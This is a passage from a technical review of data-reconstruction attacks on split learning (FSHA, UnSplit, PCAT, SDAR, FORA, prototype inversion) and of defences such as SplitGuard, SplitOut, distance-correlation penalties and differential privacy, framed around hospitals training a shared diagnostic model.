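The server can narrow the search if it has some labelled images of its own. *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) uses the information about the encoder already contained in the server's half of the network, *s*, which learns during honest training to turn the hospital's features into diagnoses. The server can put an imitation encoder in front of *s*, hold *s* fixed, and train the imitation on its own images until *s* gives the right diagnoses. This pushes the imitation's features towards the hospital's, because *s* has to be able to use them. The server then trains a decoder on the imitation's features and applies it to the hospital's features.

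Gao and Zhang train the imitation alongside the real model because they found that the imitation learned more from the successive versions of *s* than from the final version alone. They assume that the server knows nothing about the encoder's architecture but can collect labelled examples of the same task, between 0.1 and 5 per cent as many as the client has. With one layer on the client, replacing the real encoder with PCAT's imitation lowered accuracy by 0.20 percentage points on MNIST and 2.10 on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.25 and 26.31 for UnSplit's copy. With two layers, the drops were 1.09 and 4.78 points for PCAT and 34.70 and 48.88 for UnSplit.

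A good imitation of the encoder's function can still be a poor guide to its features. Zhu and colleagues first tried a similar method and found that the decoder reconstructed the server's own images well but failed on the client's. The imitation had overfitted: it had found features that *s* could classify but that differed from the client's. Their attack, SDAR (Simulator Decoding with Adversarial Regularization), adds a discriminator *D*, which learns to score the client's features high and the imitation's low. The imitation $\hat f$ then learns to reduce

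$$L_{\hat f} = \text{CE}\big(s(\hat f(X_{pub})),\, Y_{pub}\big) - \lambda_1 \log D\big(\hat f(X_{pub})\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, as before, and λ₁ sets the weight of the second term. That term falls as *D* mistakes the imitation's features for the client's. FSHA uses a discriminator to move the client's features towards the server's, whereas SDAR moves the server's features towards the client's. SDAR needs no forged gradient because the server updates only its own imitation.

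A second discriminator, which trains the decoder to produce realistic images from the client's features, matters much less than the feature discriminator. On CIFAR-10, with seven of ResNet-20's nine residual blocks on the client, the full attack had a mean squared error of 0.0212. Removing the image discriminator raised the error to 0.0234, while removing the feature discriminator raised it to 0.0579.

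On pixel values from 0 to 1, an error of 0.0212 means a pixel is typically off by about 15 per cent of the range from black to white. PCAT's typical error was 24 per cent. With only four blocks on the client, SDAR's typical error was 9 per cent and PCAT's was 15 per cent. SDAR's images looked only slightly worse than FSHA's, and the agreed task trained normally.

In these tests, the server had as many images as the client, drawn from the same collection, which favors the attacker. Giving the server only a twentieth as many images as the client raised the mean squared error only to 0.0297. Using a different architecture for the imitation raised it to 0.0258. Removing ten of CIFAR-100's 100 classes from the server's data raised it from 0.0220 to 0.0329.

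The U-shaped protocol did not stop SDAR either. The server trains a second imitation for the hospital's final layers, and randomly changes some of the labels on its own images to keep that imitation from memorising them. SDAR inferred the private labels on CIFAR-10 with about 98 per cent accuracy, and its image reconstructions were about as good as before.

SDAR and PCAT both need labelled images, and Zhu and colleagues left open whether a passive attack could work without the labels. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) introduced the feature-oriented reconstruction attack (FORA), which doesn't need them. FORA uses neither *s* nor the task, and trains the imitation only to match the client's features. One part of the loss comes from a discriminator. The other is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the averages of the two sets of features after several kernel functions have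 transformed them. When training ends, the server trains a decoder on the imitation and applies it to the features it saved from the client's final training iteration.

In the experiments, FORA used 5,000 public images from CINIC-10 to attack CIFAR-10 and 10,000 public face images from FFHQ to attack CelebA. Each attack's score is the structural similarity between its reconstructions and the client's images, which is 1 for identical images. On CIFAR-10, with the model split at the second of four points tested, FORA scored 0.830, PCAT 0.642 and UnSplit 0.101, even though PCAT had 5 per cent of the client's own data. On CelebA, the scores were 0.476, 0.316 and 0.170.

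The choice of public images mattered more for faces. FORA's score rose from 0.476 to 0.777 when the server used images from CelebA's own test set, while the equivalent change on CIFAR-10 made almost no difference. The attack seems sensitive to how a collection frames and aligns its subjects. It might therefore also work less well with retinal photographs from another clinic's camera, though this is a guess from one pair of face datasets.

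| Attack | Knowledge of the encoder's architecture | Similar images | Labels for those images | Gradients sent to the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSHA | Helpful | Needed | Not needed | Forged |
| UnSplit | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Honest |
| PCAT | Helpful | A small set | Needed | Honest |
| SDAR | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Honest |
| FORA | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Honest |

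Unlike FSHA, the passive attacks generally become less effective as the client runs more layers. FORA's structural similarity on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.926 at the first split point to 0.622 at the third and 0.030 at the fourth, where reconstruction failed. Keeping more layers on the client therefore helps against an honest-but-curious server but is not a reliable defence. Even when Zhu and colleagues moved all of ResNet-20's convolutional layers to the client, leaving the server with 650 parameters, SDAR's error was still falling at the end of training. They also found that narrower layers, which produce shorter feature vectors, made the attack harder.

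*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes a related method that an honest-but-curious client can use to copy the server's model. The client trains a substitute to produce the same outputs.

### Penalising features that resemble the inputs

Since all these attacks work from the features or from layers trained on them, one response is to train the encoder to reveal less. NoPeek, a method from Vepakomma and others, adds a penalty to the training loss. In the notation of the UnSplit paper, the client and server together minimise

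$$\alpha_1\,\text{DCOR}\big(X, f(X)\big) + \alpha_2\,L(Y, \hat Y)$$

where *L* is the ordinary error between the labels *Y* and the predictions $\hat Y$. DCOR is the logarithm of the distance correlation, a statistic that is high when inputs that lie far apart also have features that lie far apart. A larger α₁ gives the penalty more weight against the task.

Three of the passive attacks still recovered images:

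| Attack and private data | Weight of the penalty | Reconstruction, without and with the penalty | Accuracy, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit on MNIST | 1 | Error 0.065 and 0.078 | 98% and 96.34% |
| FORA on CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | Similarity 0.830 and 0.563 | 71.25% and 69.72% |
| SDAR on CIFAR-100 | 0.4 | Error 0.0220 and 0.0414 | 96.32% and 94.31%, on training data |
| SDAR on CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | Error 0.0220 and 0.0433 | 96.32% and 74.57%, on training data |

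The weights are not on a common scale, and the UnSplit comparison is rough because the protected model trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and the unprotected one for 20. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not a viable defence, since images remained recognisable at a weight of 0.8 while accuracy dropped sharply. That seems a little harsh for a weight of 0.4, which nearly doubled the reconstruction error while lowering training accuracy by two points. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* likewise reports that the penalty removed detail, especially colour, and slightly reduced accuracy, but left the structure of the images. A hospital could reasonably use the penalty to make reconstructions worse, but it would not guarantee that they fail.

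The penalty also does little to stop the server from copying the encoder's function. In PCAT, the server can train its imitation using its own layers, without the client's features, and Gao and Zhang report that NoPeek hardly affected the attack.

A hijacking server can outweigh the penalty, because the hospital controls the penalty's weight, α₁, but not the size of the gradient it receives. Pasquini and colleagues found that the penalty stopped their attack only at weights that also prevented useful training, and that it did not stop the attack when the server rescaled its own loss.

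### Sending wrong labels on purpose

A hospital can also try to detect the forgery before the attack has converged. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) does this with a test that relies on the hijacker's loss ignoring the labels. The hospital labels a batch of photographs at random. An honest server should then return unusual gradients, because fitting those labels would undo what the encoder has learned, whereas a hijacking server should return much the same gradients as before.

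After an initial period, the hospital gives about one batch in ten random labels. It records the gradients from these batches in a set *F* and does not use them to update the encoder. It divides the gradients from normal batches at random into two sets, R₁ and R₂, which together make up *R*. For any two sets, θ is the angle between their summed gradients and *d* is the difference between their average lengths. The hospital then computes

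$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\,d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\,d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2) + \kappa}$$

where κ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first product measures how far the wrong labels change the gradients, and the second measures how much normal gradients differ from one another anyway. A sigmoid function turns *S* into a score between 0 and 1. With the settings in the experiments, the score is 0.5 when the two products are equal and passes 0.9, the threshold for an honest server, when *S* reaches about 0.31.

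Honest servers soon scored close to 1 and hijackers stayed below 0.8. A single low score may be chance, especially early on, so the researchers tried several rules for raising the alarm. The "fast" rule acts on the latest score, two others average the last 10 or 20, and the "voting" rule averages the scores in groups of five and takes a majority. Each rule caught FSHA in all 100 runs on every dataset. They differed in how often they accused an honest server, and in how much of the first epoch passed before the alarm:

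| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1% false alarms, at 1.6% of the epoch | 9%, at 1.6% | 20%, at 11% | 90%, at 12% |
| Average of 10 | 0%, at 14% | 3%, at 14% | 29%, at 20% | 75%, at 14% |
| Average of 20 | 0%, at 24% | 1%, at 24% | 21%, at 33% | 45%, at 26% |
| Voting | 0%, at 55% | 0%, at 55% | 2%, at 70% | 11%, at 65% |

False alarms are more common on harder tasks because a model that has learned little responds similarly to true and random labels. On CIFAR-100, the fast rule would have stopped nine out of ten honest training runs, so its perfect detection rate means very little. The voting rule is far more usable, but it lets the attack run for more than 500 batches.

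When the fast rule detected the attack, the attacker had recovered little more than random noise. By the time the voting rule detected it, the reconstructed digits and clothes were clearer, but the CIFAR images still lacked the features that distinguish one picture from another. Harder tasks delay detection and also slow the attacker. The tests covered only these four benchmarks, so it is unknown whether the attacker's slower progress would offset the later detection on retinal photographs.

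SplitGuard adds little overhead for the hospital. Test accuracy after three epochs was about the same with and without it, and an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 24.16 seconds instead of 19.73.

The researchers also considered a simpler check, in which the client trains a small classifier on its own features and looks for poor accuracy. This doesn't work, because hijacked features still contain enough information for classification. Even when they simulated a server that trained the client on random labels, a linear classifier on the MNIST features reached 91.54 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.13 per cent after honest training.

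### Comparing the gradients with a local simulation

In *SplitOut*, Erdoğan and colleagues replaced the deliberate mistakes with a comparison of gradients. Before the real training starts, the hospital trains the whole network by itself for one epoch on about 1 per cent of its data, which takes only seven to nine batches on the benchmarks. This gives it a small set of gradients that it knows came from honest training. During the real training, it checks whether each gradient from the server resembles them.

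The comparison uses the local outlier factor, a standard method for finding unusual data points. For a gradient *p*, the hospital finds its *k* nearest neighbours in the honest collection and computes

$$\text{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{density}(q)}{\text{density}(p)}$$

where *N*<sub>k</sub>(*p*) is the set of those neighbours, and the density around a point is high when its own neighbours are close. A value near 1 means that *p* lies in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions. A higher value marks an outlier. The hospital stops training if most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

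This works because honest gradients lie close together and forged ones are widely spread. SplitOut detected FSHA in all 100 runs on each of the same four benchmarks, after little more than 1 per cent of the first epoch, about as soon as it had ten gradients to vote on. The attacker's reconstructions were still poor by then. SplitOut raised no false alarms on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, but it falsely flagged 2 per cent of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and 14 per cent on CIFAR-100.

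Training locally on more data can remove the remaining false alarms, but the false-alarm rate does not fall steadily. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 14 to 41 per cent when the hospital used 10 per cent of its data for the simulation, returned to 14 per cent when it used 25 per cent, and reached zero when it used 50 per cent. A hospital that can train the whole network on half its data has less reason to use split learning to save computation, although it may still want to learn from other hospitals' patients.

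SplitOut also requires the hospital to know roughly what the server's half looks like, which the basic protocol does not guarantee. In one test, the hospital simulated a network with 1.8 million parameters when the real one had 3.3 million. It still caught every attack, with false alarm rates of 4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 6 per cent on CIFAR-100, but it used 75 per cent of its data for the simulation.

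SplitOut detects attacks much earlier than SplitGuard, with a similar false alarm rate and fewer settings to tune, but it requires local training. Both were tested on small images and against attacks that align the client's features with the server's, so a different hijacking method might produce gradients that neither detector flags. Researchers have also studied adaptive attackers, who know that the client may be running such checks.

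Even if the hospital detects the attack early, the server can keep the feature vectors it has already received. With 64 photographs per batch, it has 640 vectors after ten batches. FSHA's decoder can't yet reconstruct the photographs from them, but the server can try another attack.

Detecting forged gradients protects a hospital against a malicious server but not against an honest-but-curious one, which trains honestly and forges nothing. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* compared FSHA and FORA on CIFAR-10 with a third detector running, the Gradients Scrutinizer, which checks whether photographs with the same label produce more similar gradients than photographs with different labels. It caught FSHA early enough to spoil the reconstructions. FORA leaves the gradients unchanged, and its reconstructions were almost as good as those from FSHA with no detector running.

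## Why differentially private training does not stop the hijacking attack

A hospital that can't rely on detecting the attack might instead train its encoder with differential privacy. The standard method, DP-SGD, adds noise to the gradients each time the hospital updates the encoder's weights. Gawron and Stubbings ran FSHA against a client that trained this way, and the server still reconstructed the private images. DP-SGD limits what the weights reveal about any one photograph, but in split learning the server receives the features of every photograph, and DP-SGD adds no noise to those. The hospital can add noise to the features too, but protecting the vector for a single photograph takes far more noise than protecting an average over many.

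### Running the attack against a private optimiser

In ordinary training, the hospital averages the weight gradients from the *B* photographs in a batch. In DP-SGD, it first clips each photograph's gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> to a maximum length *c*, then adds Gaussian noise *w* to the sum:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{clip}_c(g_i) + w\Big)$$

Replacing one photograph changes the sum by at most 2*c*, so adding noise proportional to *c* gives each update a finite ε. The hospital can then calculate a total ε for all of training.

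Gawron and Stubbings reused the published FSHA code with as few changes as possible. They switched the client to a private optimiser from the TensorFlow Privacy library. The client still computed its weight gradients from the server's forged signal, but then clipped them and added noise before each update. It sent its features to the server unprotected.

They began with MNIST, using batches of 64 images, so 10,000 iterations are about ten passes through the 60,000 training images:

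| ε | Iterations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 10,000 | Successful |
| 100 | 10,000 | Much lower error than at ε = 10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | Poor, but the error was still falling |
| 10 | 100,000 | Very low error |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | Much higher error than at ε = 10, but still falling |

The noise slowed the attack, which needs only about 1,000 iterations on MNIST without it. Gawron and Stubbings conclude that differential privacy "can at most delay FSHA convergence". They demonstrated this for ε = 10, but for ε = 0.5 they extrapolated it from an error curve.

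The paper leaves some doubt about what these values of ε mean. Its setup description gives δ as 0, while its MNIST results give δ as 1/*N*, or about 0.000017. Gaussian noise can't satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0 at any finite ε, so 1/*N* is presumably the intended value. The paper also omits the clipping threshold and the noise multiplier, so readers can't check ε. This matters when comparing the two runs at ε = 10. The longer run had ten times as many updates, so it needed more noise per update to keep the same ε. If the client used the same noise in both runs, the longer one had a larger ε than the paper states. The evidence consists of sample pictures and error curves, with no table of final errors and no repeated runs.

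Gawron and Stubbings also tested Fashion-MNIST with one category missing from the server's public images. With t-shirts and tops missing, the server could still reconstruct their shapes, although the private optimiser blurred details such as logos. Other garments in the dataset resemble t-shirts, so the researchers next removed bags, the category least like the others. Without differential privacy, the server reconstructed some bags as shoes. With differential privacy, the reconstructions were blurrier but had roughly the right shapes. The researchers suggest that the noise acted as a regulariser, keeping the encoder from fitting the server's target too closely. This explanation is a guess from a few pictures, but the test does show that the reconstructions depend heavily on the server's public data.

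### What the optimiser's guarantee covers

The server can still steer the encoder under DP-SGD because the forged gradients push consistently in one direction, while the noise changes at random with each update. Suppose each update moves the weights 1 unit in the server's chosen direction and the noise moves them about 10 units at random along the same line. After 10,000 updates, the server's pushes add up to 10,000 units and the noise to only about 1,000, because random steps largely cancel. Honest training relies on the same cancellation. As Gawron and Stubbings point out, FSHA requires only that the client's encoder can learn, which any useful system has to allow.

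Pasquini and colleagues overcame a client's distance-correlation penalty by multiplying the adversarial loss by 25. This would achieve little against a client that uses clipping, which caps the length of every gradient. But clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction. They also note that clipping the server's gradients weakens the training signal from an honest server.

The features are a separate problem. At any point in training, the encoder has particular weights and turns a photograph *x* into exactly one feature vector, *f*(*x*). Take another photograph *x′* with different features, and let *S* be the set containing only *f*(*x*). The encoder outputs a member of *S* with probability 1 for *x* and probability 0 for *x′*, so the definition of differential privacy requires

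$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \delta$$

No finite ε satisfies this condition unless δ is 1, and every mechanism satisfies a guarantee with δ = 1. One pair of photographs with different features is enough to rule out any guarantee with a smaller δ. In language models, nearly every pair of distinct inputs would be enough. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) cites a proof that distinct inputs to a language model almost surely produce distinct activations.

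The ε for DP-SGD limits what the encoder's weights reveal, but it doesn't cover what the hospital reveals by applying those weights to a photograph and sending out the result, *f*(*x*). This remains true when the server doesn't know the weights, even though their random training noise then makes *f*(*x*) uncertain to the server. Hidden weights can make an attack harder, but they don't extend the guarantee to *f*(*x*). Nor does the rule that further processing can't weaken differential privacy, because it covers only what the server computes from the noisy weights alone, and the hospital computes *f*(*x*) from the photograph itself.

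Other researchers describe the same gap. *Power Mechanism* (Vepakomma and Ponkshe, 2025) compares privacy methods and lists DP-SGD as protecting model weights but not training activations. The survey *Oops!… They Stole it Again* lists differential privacy as a defence against data reconstruction but not against FSHA.

Mao, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking*, measured what DP-SGD does against an honest-but-curious server that infers a property of the client's data, such as a user's age group:

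| Data | Attack accuracy without a defence | With DP-SGD at ε = 1 | With DP-SGD at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (film ratings) | Over 80% | 78.65% | 76.18% |
| BookCrossing (book ratings) | Over 79% | 74.96% | 74.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Over 87% | 79.37% | 79.35% |
| MNIST | Over 94% | 54.26% | 54.57% |

DP-SGD helped a great deal on MNIST and much less on the other three datasets. Quadrupling ε hardly changed the attack's accuracy on any of the four, and slightly lowered it on the two ratings datasets. If the noise were protecting the features, weakening privacy in this way should have made the attack noticeably easier.

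### Whether a smaller ε or a shorter run would have worked

Gawron and Stubbings did not reconstruct the digits well at ε = 10 after 10,000 iterations, or at ε = 0.5 after 100,000. A hospital could reasonably respond by choosing a small ε and stopping early. Because the total ε depends on the number of updates, a hospital that keeps to its privacy budget stops when the budget runs out, even if the server sends false validation errors to prolong the training. Gawron and Stubbings expected more iterations to reduce the error at ε = 0.5, but the hospital could allow more only by exceeding its budget or adding more noise to every update. The objection is therefore stronger than Gawron and Stubbings allow, at least for hijacking.

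A privacy budget small enough to stop the attacker may also leave the hospital with a model too inaccurate for diagnosis. Gawron and Stubbings don't report how accurate an honestly trained model would have been with the same noise and number of iterations, but *SplitFed* (2020), which introduced the parallel form of split learning, gives some indication. With ε = 0.5 for the client's training and no noise on the features, its model reached only about 78 per cent accuracy on MNIST after 50 rounds, and it learned more slowly than without differential privacy.

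Slowing the attack could give the hospital more time to catch the server. Erdoğan and colleagues argue that the client should run SplitGuard while its private optimiser slows the attack. This is plausible, but the noise might also delay detection, because SplitGuard works poorly before the model has learned much.

A small ε can defeat FSHA and still leave the photographs exposed to a passive attack such as UnSplit. Suppose the hospital never updates the encoder. The weights then depend on no one's data, so ε = 0, the smallest possible value, and the server can't hijack them. But the hospital still sends the features of every photograph, and UnSplit works almost as well against an untrained encoder as against a trained one.

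### Compressing the data first

After finding that noise on the gradients only delayed the attack, Gawron and Stubbings tried removing detail from the images before training. They used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of images and describes each image by how much of each pattern it contains. They compressed CelebA faces to as few as four or two components and ran the hijacking attack for up to 100,000 iterations. The client was supposedly learning to classify the faces as male or female.

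The recovered faces were no longer identifiable, although the researchers warn that some remaining features might be unique to a person. This protection holds however the server behaves, because a forged gradient can't make the encoder reveal detail it never receives. But compression adds no randomness, and the attacker can still infer sensitive properties from what remains. Gawron and Stubbings don't report the classifier's accuracy on the compressed images. Predicting a celebrity's sex probably needs little detail, but a retinal diagnosis may depend on a few tiny lesions that keeping only a handful of components would remove.

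*LightSplit* (2026) instead compresses the features by projecting them onto fewer dimensions. Compression factors of 8, 16 and 32 reduced the structural similarity between SDAR's reconstructions and the originals by 37, 44 and 58 per cent respectively. Against FORA, a measure of perceptual difference from the originals rose by about 35 per cent at all three factors. The projection did little against UnSplit, whose error rose by at most 27 per cent on MNIST and 9 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy stayed close to that of the uncompressed system. However, these attacks are all passive, and a malicious server could in principle train the encoder to put the most revealing information into the dimensions that the projection keeps. It can't do this when the hospital compresses the images themselves.

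### Adding noise to the features

To get a guarantee for the features, the hospital has to clip each vector to length *R* and add noise, as it would for a prototype. If *a* and *b* are the clipped vectors for two photographs, then

$$\lVert a-b\rVert \le \lVert a\rVert + \lVert b\rVert \le 2R$$

so replacing one photograph can move the released vector by up to 2*R*, compared with 2*R*/*n* for the mean of *n* vectors. A single vector therefore needs *n* times as much noise as the mean for the same guarantee.

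Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, use a standard formula for the noise, where *s* is the sensitivity:

$$\text{standard deviation} = \frac{s\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With *R* = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, each coordinate of a single vector needs noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7. If the vector has 50 coordinates, the noise has a typical length of about 69, which obscures a vector that is at most 1 unit long. For the mean of 100 vectors, the noise has a typical length of about 0.69, so the mean may still be usable.

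Split learning also releases each photograph's features in every epoch. If the encoder changes slowly, the server can average the noisy copies to cancel some of the noise. The privacy accounting therefore has to cover every release. In the simplest accounting, ten releases at ε = 2 have a combined ε of 20, although tighter methods can give a lower total.

In return, the guarantee for each release holds against a malicious server. The hospital clips and adds noise after running the encoder, so the 2*R* limit applies whatever the server has trained the encoder to do. But noise on the features alone doesn't fully protect the photographs, because the hospital also uses them to update the encoder, and later features depend on the updated weights. *SplitFed* deals with this by using DP-SGD for the client's weights and a separate noise layer for the features, and adding the two values of ε.

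Vepakomma and Ponkshe avoid repeated releases. In their method for tabular data, the client trains its own encoder together with a small local classifier. It penalises features that reveal too much, estimates the privacy level of each example, and sends the features to the server once. They report that this prevents feature-space hijacking. The client finishes training the encoder before sending the features and takes no gradients from the server, so a dishonest server cannot influence what the encoder learns.

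### Measured protection and accuracy

Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of feature noise on MNIST in *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*. Their attacker trained a decoder on images paired with the features that the client's encoder produced for them. The client added noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. At a noise scale of 0.1, the attacker could reconstruct the digits almost completely. At 0.5, the reconstructions kept the broad structure but lost some of the clearer details, and at 1.0 they were unrecognisable.

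In a variant that added the noise during training, accuracy was 98.24 per cent at a noise scale of 0.5, but Titcombe and colleagues did not clip the features or calculate an ε. Without clipping, an encoder can learn to produce features so large that the noise has little effect, so the noise scale alone is a poor measure of privacy. Titcombe and colleagues also mention an earlier study of heart recordings by Abuadbba and others, who did state an ε and found a much larger loss of accuracy.

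Studies that report an ε for the features generally find a substantial cost:

| Source | Data | ε for the features | Accuracy without feature noise | Accuracy with feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuadbba and others, as cited by Titcombe and colleagues | Heart recordings | 10 | 98.9% | About 90% |
| *SplitFed*, with DP-SGD at ε = 0.5 | MNIST | 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 | About 78% | About 40%, 64%, 73% and 77% |
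| Pham and colleagues | MNIST | 2 | 99.2% | About 73% |
| Mao and colleagues | MNIST | 1 and 4 | 98.0% | 76.6% and 94.1% |
| Mao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 1 and 4 | 76.2% | 65.3% and 74.4% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the same ε can represent different guarantees. Pham and colleagues, for example, limit every feature to between 0 and 1 and treat the sensitivity as 1. That is correct for one coordinate, but replacing a photograph can change all of them. With 1,000 coordinates, the whole vector can move by about 32. The stated ε therefore seems to cover only one coordinate at a time, and protecting the whole vector would need much more noise than the amount that already reduced accuracy to 73 per cent.

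Pham and colleagues also found that a client that wants more privacy than its partners loses more accuracy. When all five clients added noise at ε = 2, their accuracy averaged 73.4 per cent. When only one did, its accuracy was 66.3 per cent while the others kept 98.8 per cent, because the server's layers had adapted to clean features. The researchers recovered most of the difference by also training the server's layers on noisy copies of the features, which raised the lone client's accuracy to 72.8 per cent.

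Pham and colleagues also tested where to add the noise, trying the image and the output of each encoder layer. Noise on the image spoiled reconstructions but reduced accuracy the most. For a similar loss of accuracy, noise in the second group of convolutional layers gave about twice as much protection as noise in the first, measured by how little the reconstructions resembled the originals. A client has to run more of the network to add noise there.

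Mao and colleagues tested feature noise against FSHA. Their client keeps only the largest activations, clips them, sets some to zero at random, and adds Laplace noise. On MNIST, this defence raised the attacker's error from 0.02 to 1.92 at ε = 4, and the reconstructed images no longer showed the digits. This is the clearest evidence that feature noise can stop the hijacking attack, which gradient noise did not.

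The result is weaker evidence of how much noise is enough. The error on MNIST barely changed, from 1.98 at ε = 0.1 to 1.91 at ε = 8. The paper's settings may explain this. For the listed MNIST network, they imply Laplace noise with a scale of 320 at ε = 4, while clipping limits activations to at most 10. Features this noisy would be almost useless to both an attacker and the model. The model's 94 per cent accuracy probably depends heavily on the server, which held the other half of every image in this experiment. A server with no images of its own would have only the noisy features to learn from.

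The results for film ratings in the same study do change with ε. The attacker's error was 4.49 at ε = 1, 0.27 at ε = 4 and 0.10 at ε = 8, compared with 0.0003 without the defence. The researchers therefore suggest a fairly low ε, such as 1, for recommendation systems.

In *Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026), each client added noise to its images, and a server averaged the resulting features over groups of at least three clients before the rest of the network used them. With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the structural similarity between the original and reconstructed images was 0.949 without a defence, 0.922 with noise alone, 0.752 with averaging alone and 0.547 with both. The final model lost 2 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

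Averaging reduced the similarity more than noise did in that test, but the results were mixed for other networks, and with ResNet-50 the noise alone slightly increased the similarity. Zaland and colleagues give the amount of noise but no ε for these experiments. The server must also receive each client's features before averaging them, so the hospitals would have to trust it.

### Language models

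Recent work has moved to language models, where a hospital might run the first layers on a patient's messages and have a server run the remaining layers. *PrivTune* (2025) notes that existing defences for split fine-tuning typically rely on differential privacy noise. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, some of these defences randomly replace words in the text with similar ones, and others add noise to the embeddings (the vectors that represent words or word pieces), the activations or the gradients.

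Text can be easier than images to recover from noisy features. Fan and Wang attacked split inference using an honest-but-curious server that knows the client's layers. The server searches for embeddings that would produce the activations it received, then replaces each one with the nearest entry in the model's vocabulary. Without a defence, 96 to 100 per cent of the recovered word pieces were correct across ten Qwen and Falcon models, including in conversations between patients and doctors. Fan and Wang report that reconstructions stayed accurate under common defences such as Gaussian noise. Matching to the nearest entry probably helps, because a slightly wrong embedding is still closest to the right word.

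They also found that noise in a carefully chosen direction weakened the attack more than the same amount spread evenly. Their own defence, PriPert, searches for noise that makes reconstruction harder without changing the server's output much. Because this noise depends on the private text, the usual formula for Gaussian noise can't give its ε.

Enough noise does protect text. *SpliTEE* (2026) combines noise with hardware that isolates part of the computation from the server. Without noise, 71.77 per cent of the word pieces in the attacker's reconstruction were correct, and cleanup by a language model raised this to 89.20 per cent. With noise, an attacker who knew how the noise worked got 12.72 per cent correct, some of which would be common words that unrelated prompts share, and the language model recovered little more. *SpliTEE* tested values of ε larger than it recommends and concludes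 that ε = 1 is safe for prompts.

Both tests used split inference, in which the server sends no training gradients. Fine-tuning gives an attacker more information. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared defences on three text datasets, including one of mental-health conversations. Existing defences could weaken an attack that decodes the activations directly, but three stronger attacks still recovered much of the text in most settings. The paper's own defence, PrivPair, reduced recovery by two of those three almost to zero, but the third, BiSR, remained the hardest to suppress.

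## Reconstructing inputs from class prototypes

The server in a prototype-based system can have little influence over clients' training. In Zhang and colleagues' system, MPFT, every client uses the same frozen image encoder, so nothing the server sends can change how photographs become features. The "prototype-based feature space hijacking attack" that they ran against MPFT is therefore prototype inversion, which searches for an image that matches an uploaded prototype without altering any client's training.

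Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 paper for the attack, by Vepakomma and others, on preventing face reconstruction in distributed inference. In distributed inference the network is already trained, so the attacker has no training gradients to forge. Wang and colleagues took the name from Zhang and colleagues and shortened it to FSH. They call the attack active, in contrast to membership inference, although their attacker only reads prototypes and sends the clients nothing.

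| | FSHA | Prototype inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | A malicious server | Anyone with a prototype and the encoder |
| Control of the client's gradients | The server forges them | None |
| Knowledge of the encoder | Only the shape of its output | A working copy |
| Data needed | Images similar to the private ones | None for the basic search |
| Target | The features of each private image | Usually the mean for a class |
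| Result | An approximation of each private image | An input with similar features |

In FedProto, each client's training pulls its prototypes towards the global ones, so a malicious server could move a client's features by sending false global prototypes. This would be closer to hijacking, but the server would control only one target vector per class, and the client would still compute its own classification error and set the strength of the pull. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this attack.

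### Searching for a matching image

Let φ be the attacker's copy of the encoder and *p*\* the target prototype. In Wang and colleagues' version, the attacker looks for the image *x* that minimises

$$L(x) = \lVert \varphi(x) - p^{*} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{TV}\,\text{TV}(x)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the image's features and the prototype. The second is UnSplit's smoothness penalty, the total variation, with a weight of 0.001. The search goes like this:

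1. The attacker runs a dummy image through φ and computes *L*.
2. It works backwards through φ to find how each pixel affects *L*.
3. It adjusts the pixels to reduce *L*, using Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.01. The encoder's weights stay fixed.
4. It repeats this for up to 10,000 steps, stopping early if *L* has hardly improved for 300 steps.

The attack is UnSplit's image search, except that the attacker already has the encoder's weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attack computes prototypes with the client's own encoder, which gives the attacker an advantage that a real server might not have. Their clients fine-tune small adapters inside a public encoder, and in FedProto they upload no weights, so the server might have only the public part of the encoder.

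When the clients added no noise, the cosine similarity between the recovered features and the target prototype, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.9999 on all three benchmarks, and the nearest class prototype was always the right one. But the search is designed to bring the features close to the prototype, so these scores mainly show that the optimiser works. Wang and colleagues' third measure compares the recovered features with those of real images from the class, but none of the three measures compares the recovered image with a private photograph.

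### Why a match can look like nothing

Wang and colleagues' prototypes each have 512 numbers, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. For any such photograph, there are at least 150,016 independent ways to change the pixels slightly without changing the features, to a first approximation. The smoothness penalty favours some matching images over others, but it isn't based on any information about which one the client holds.

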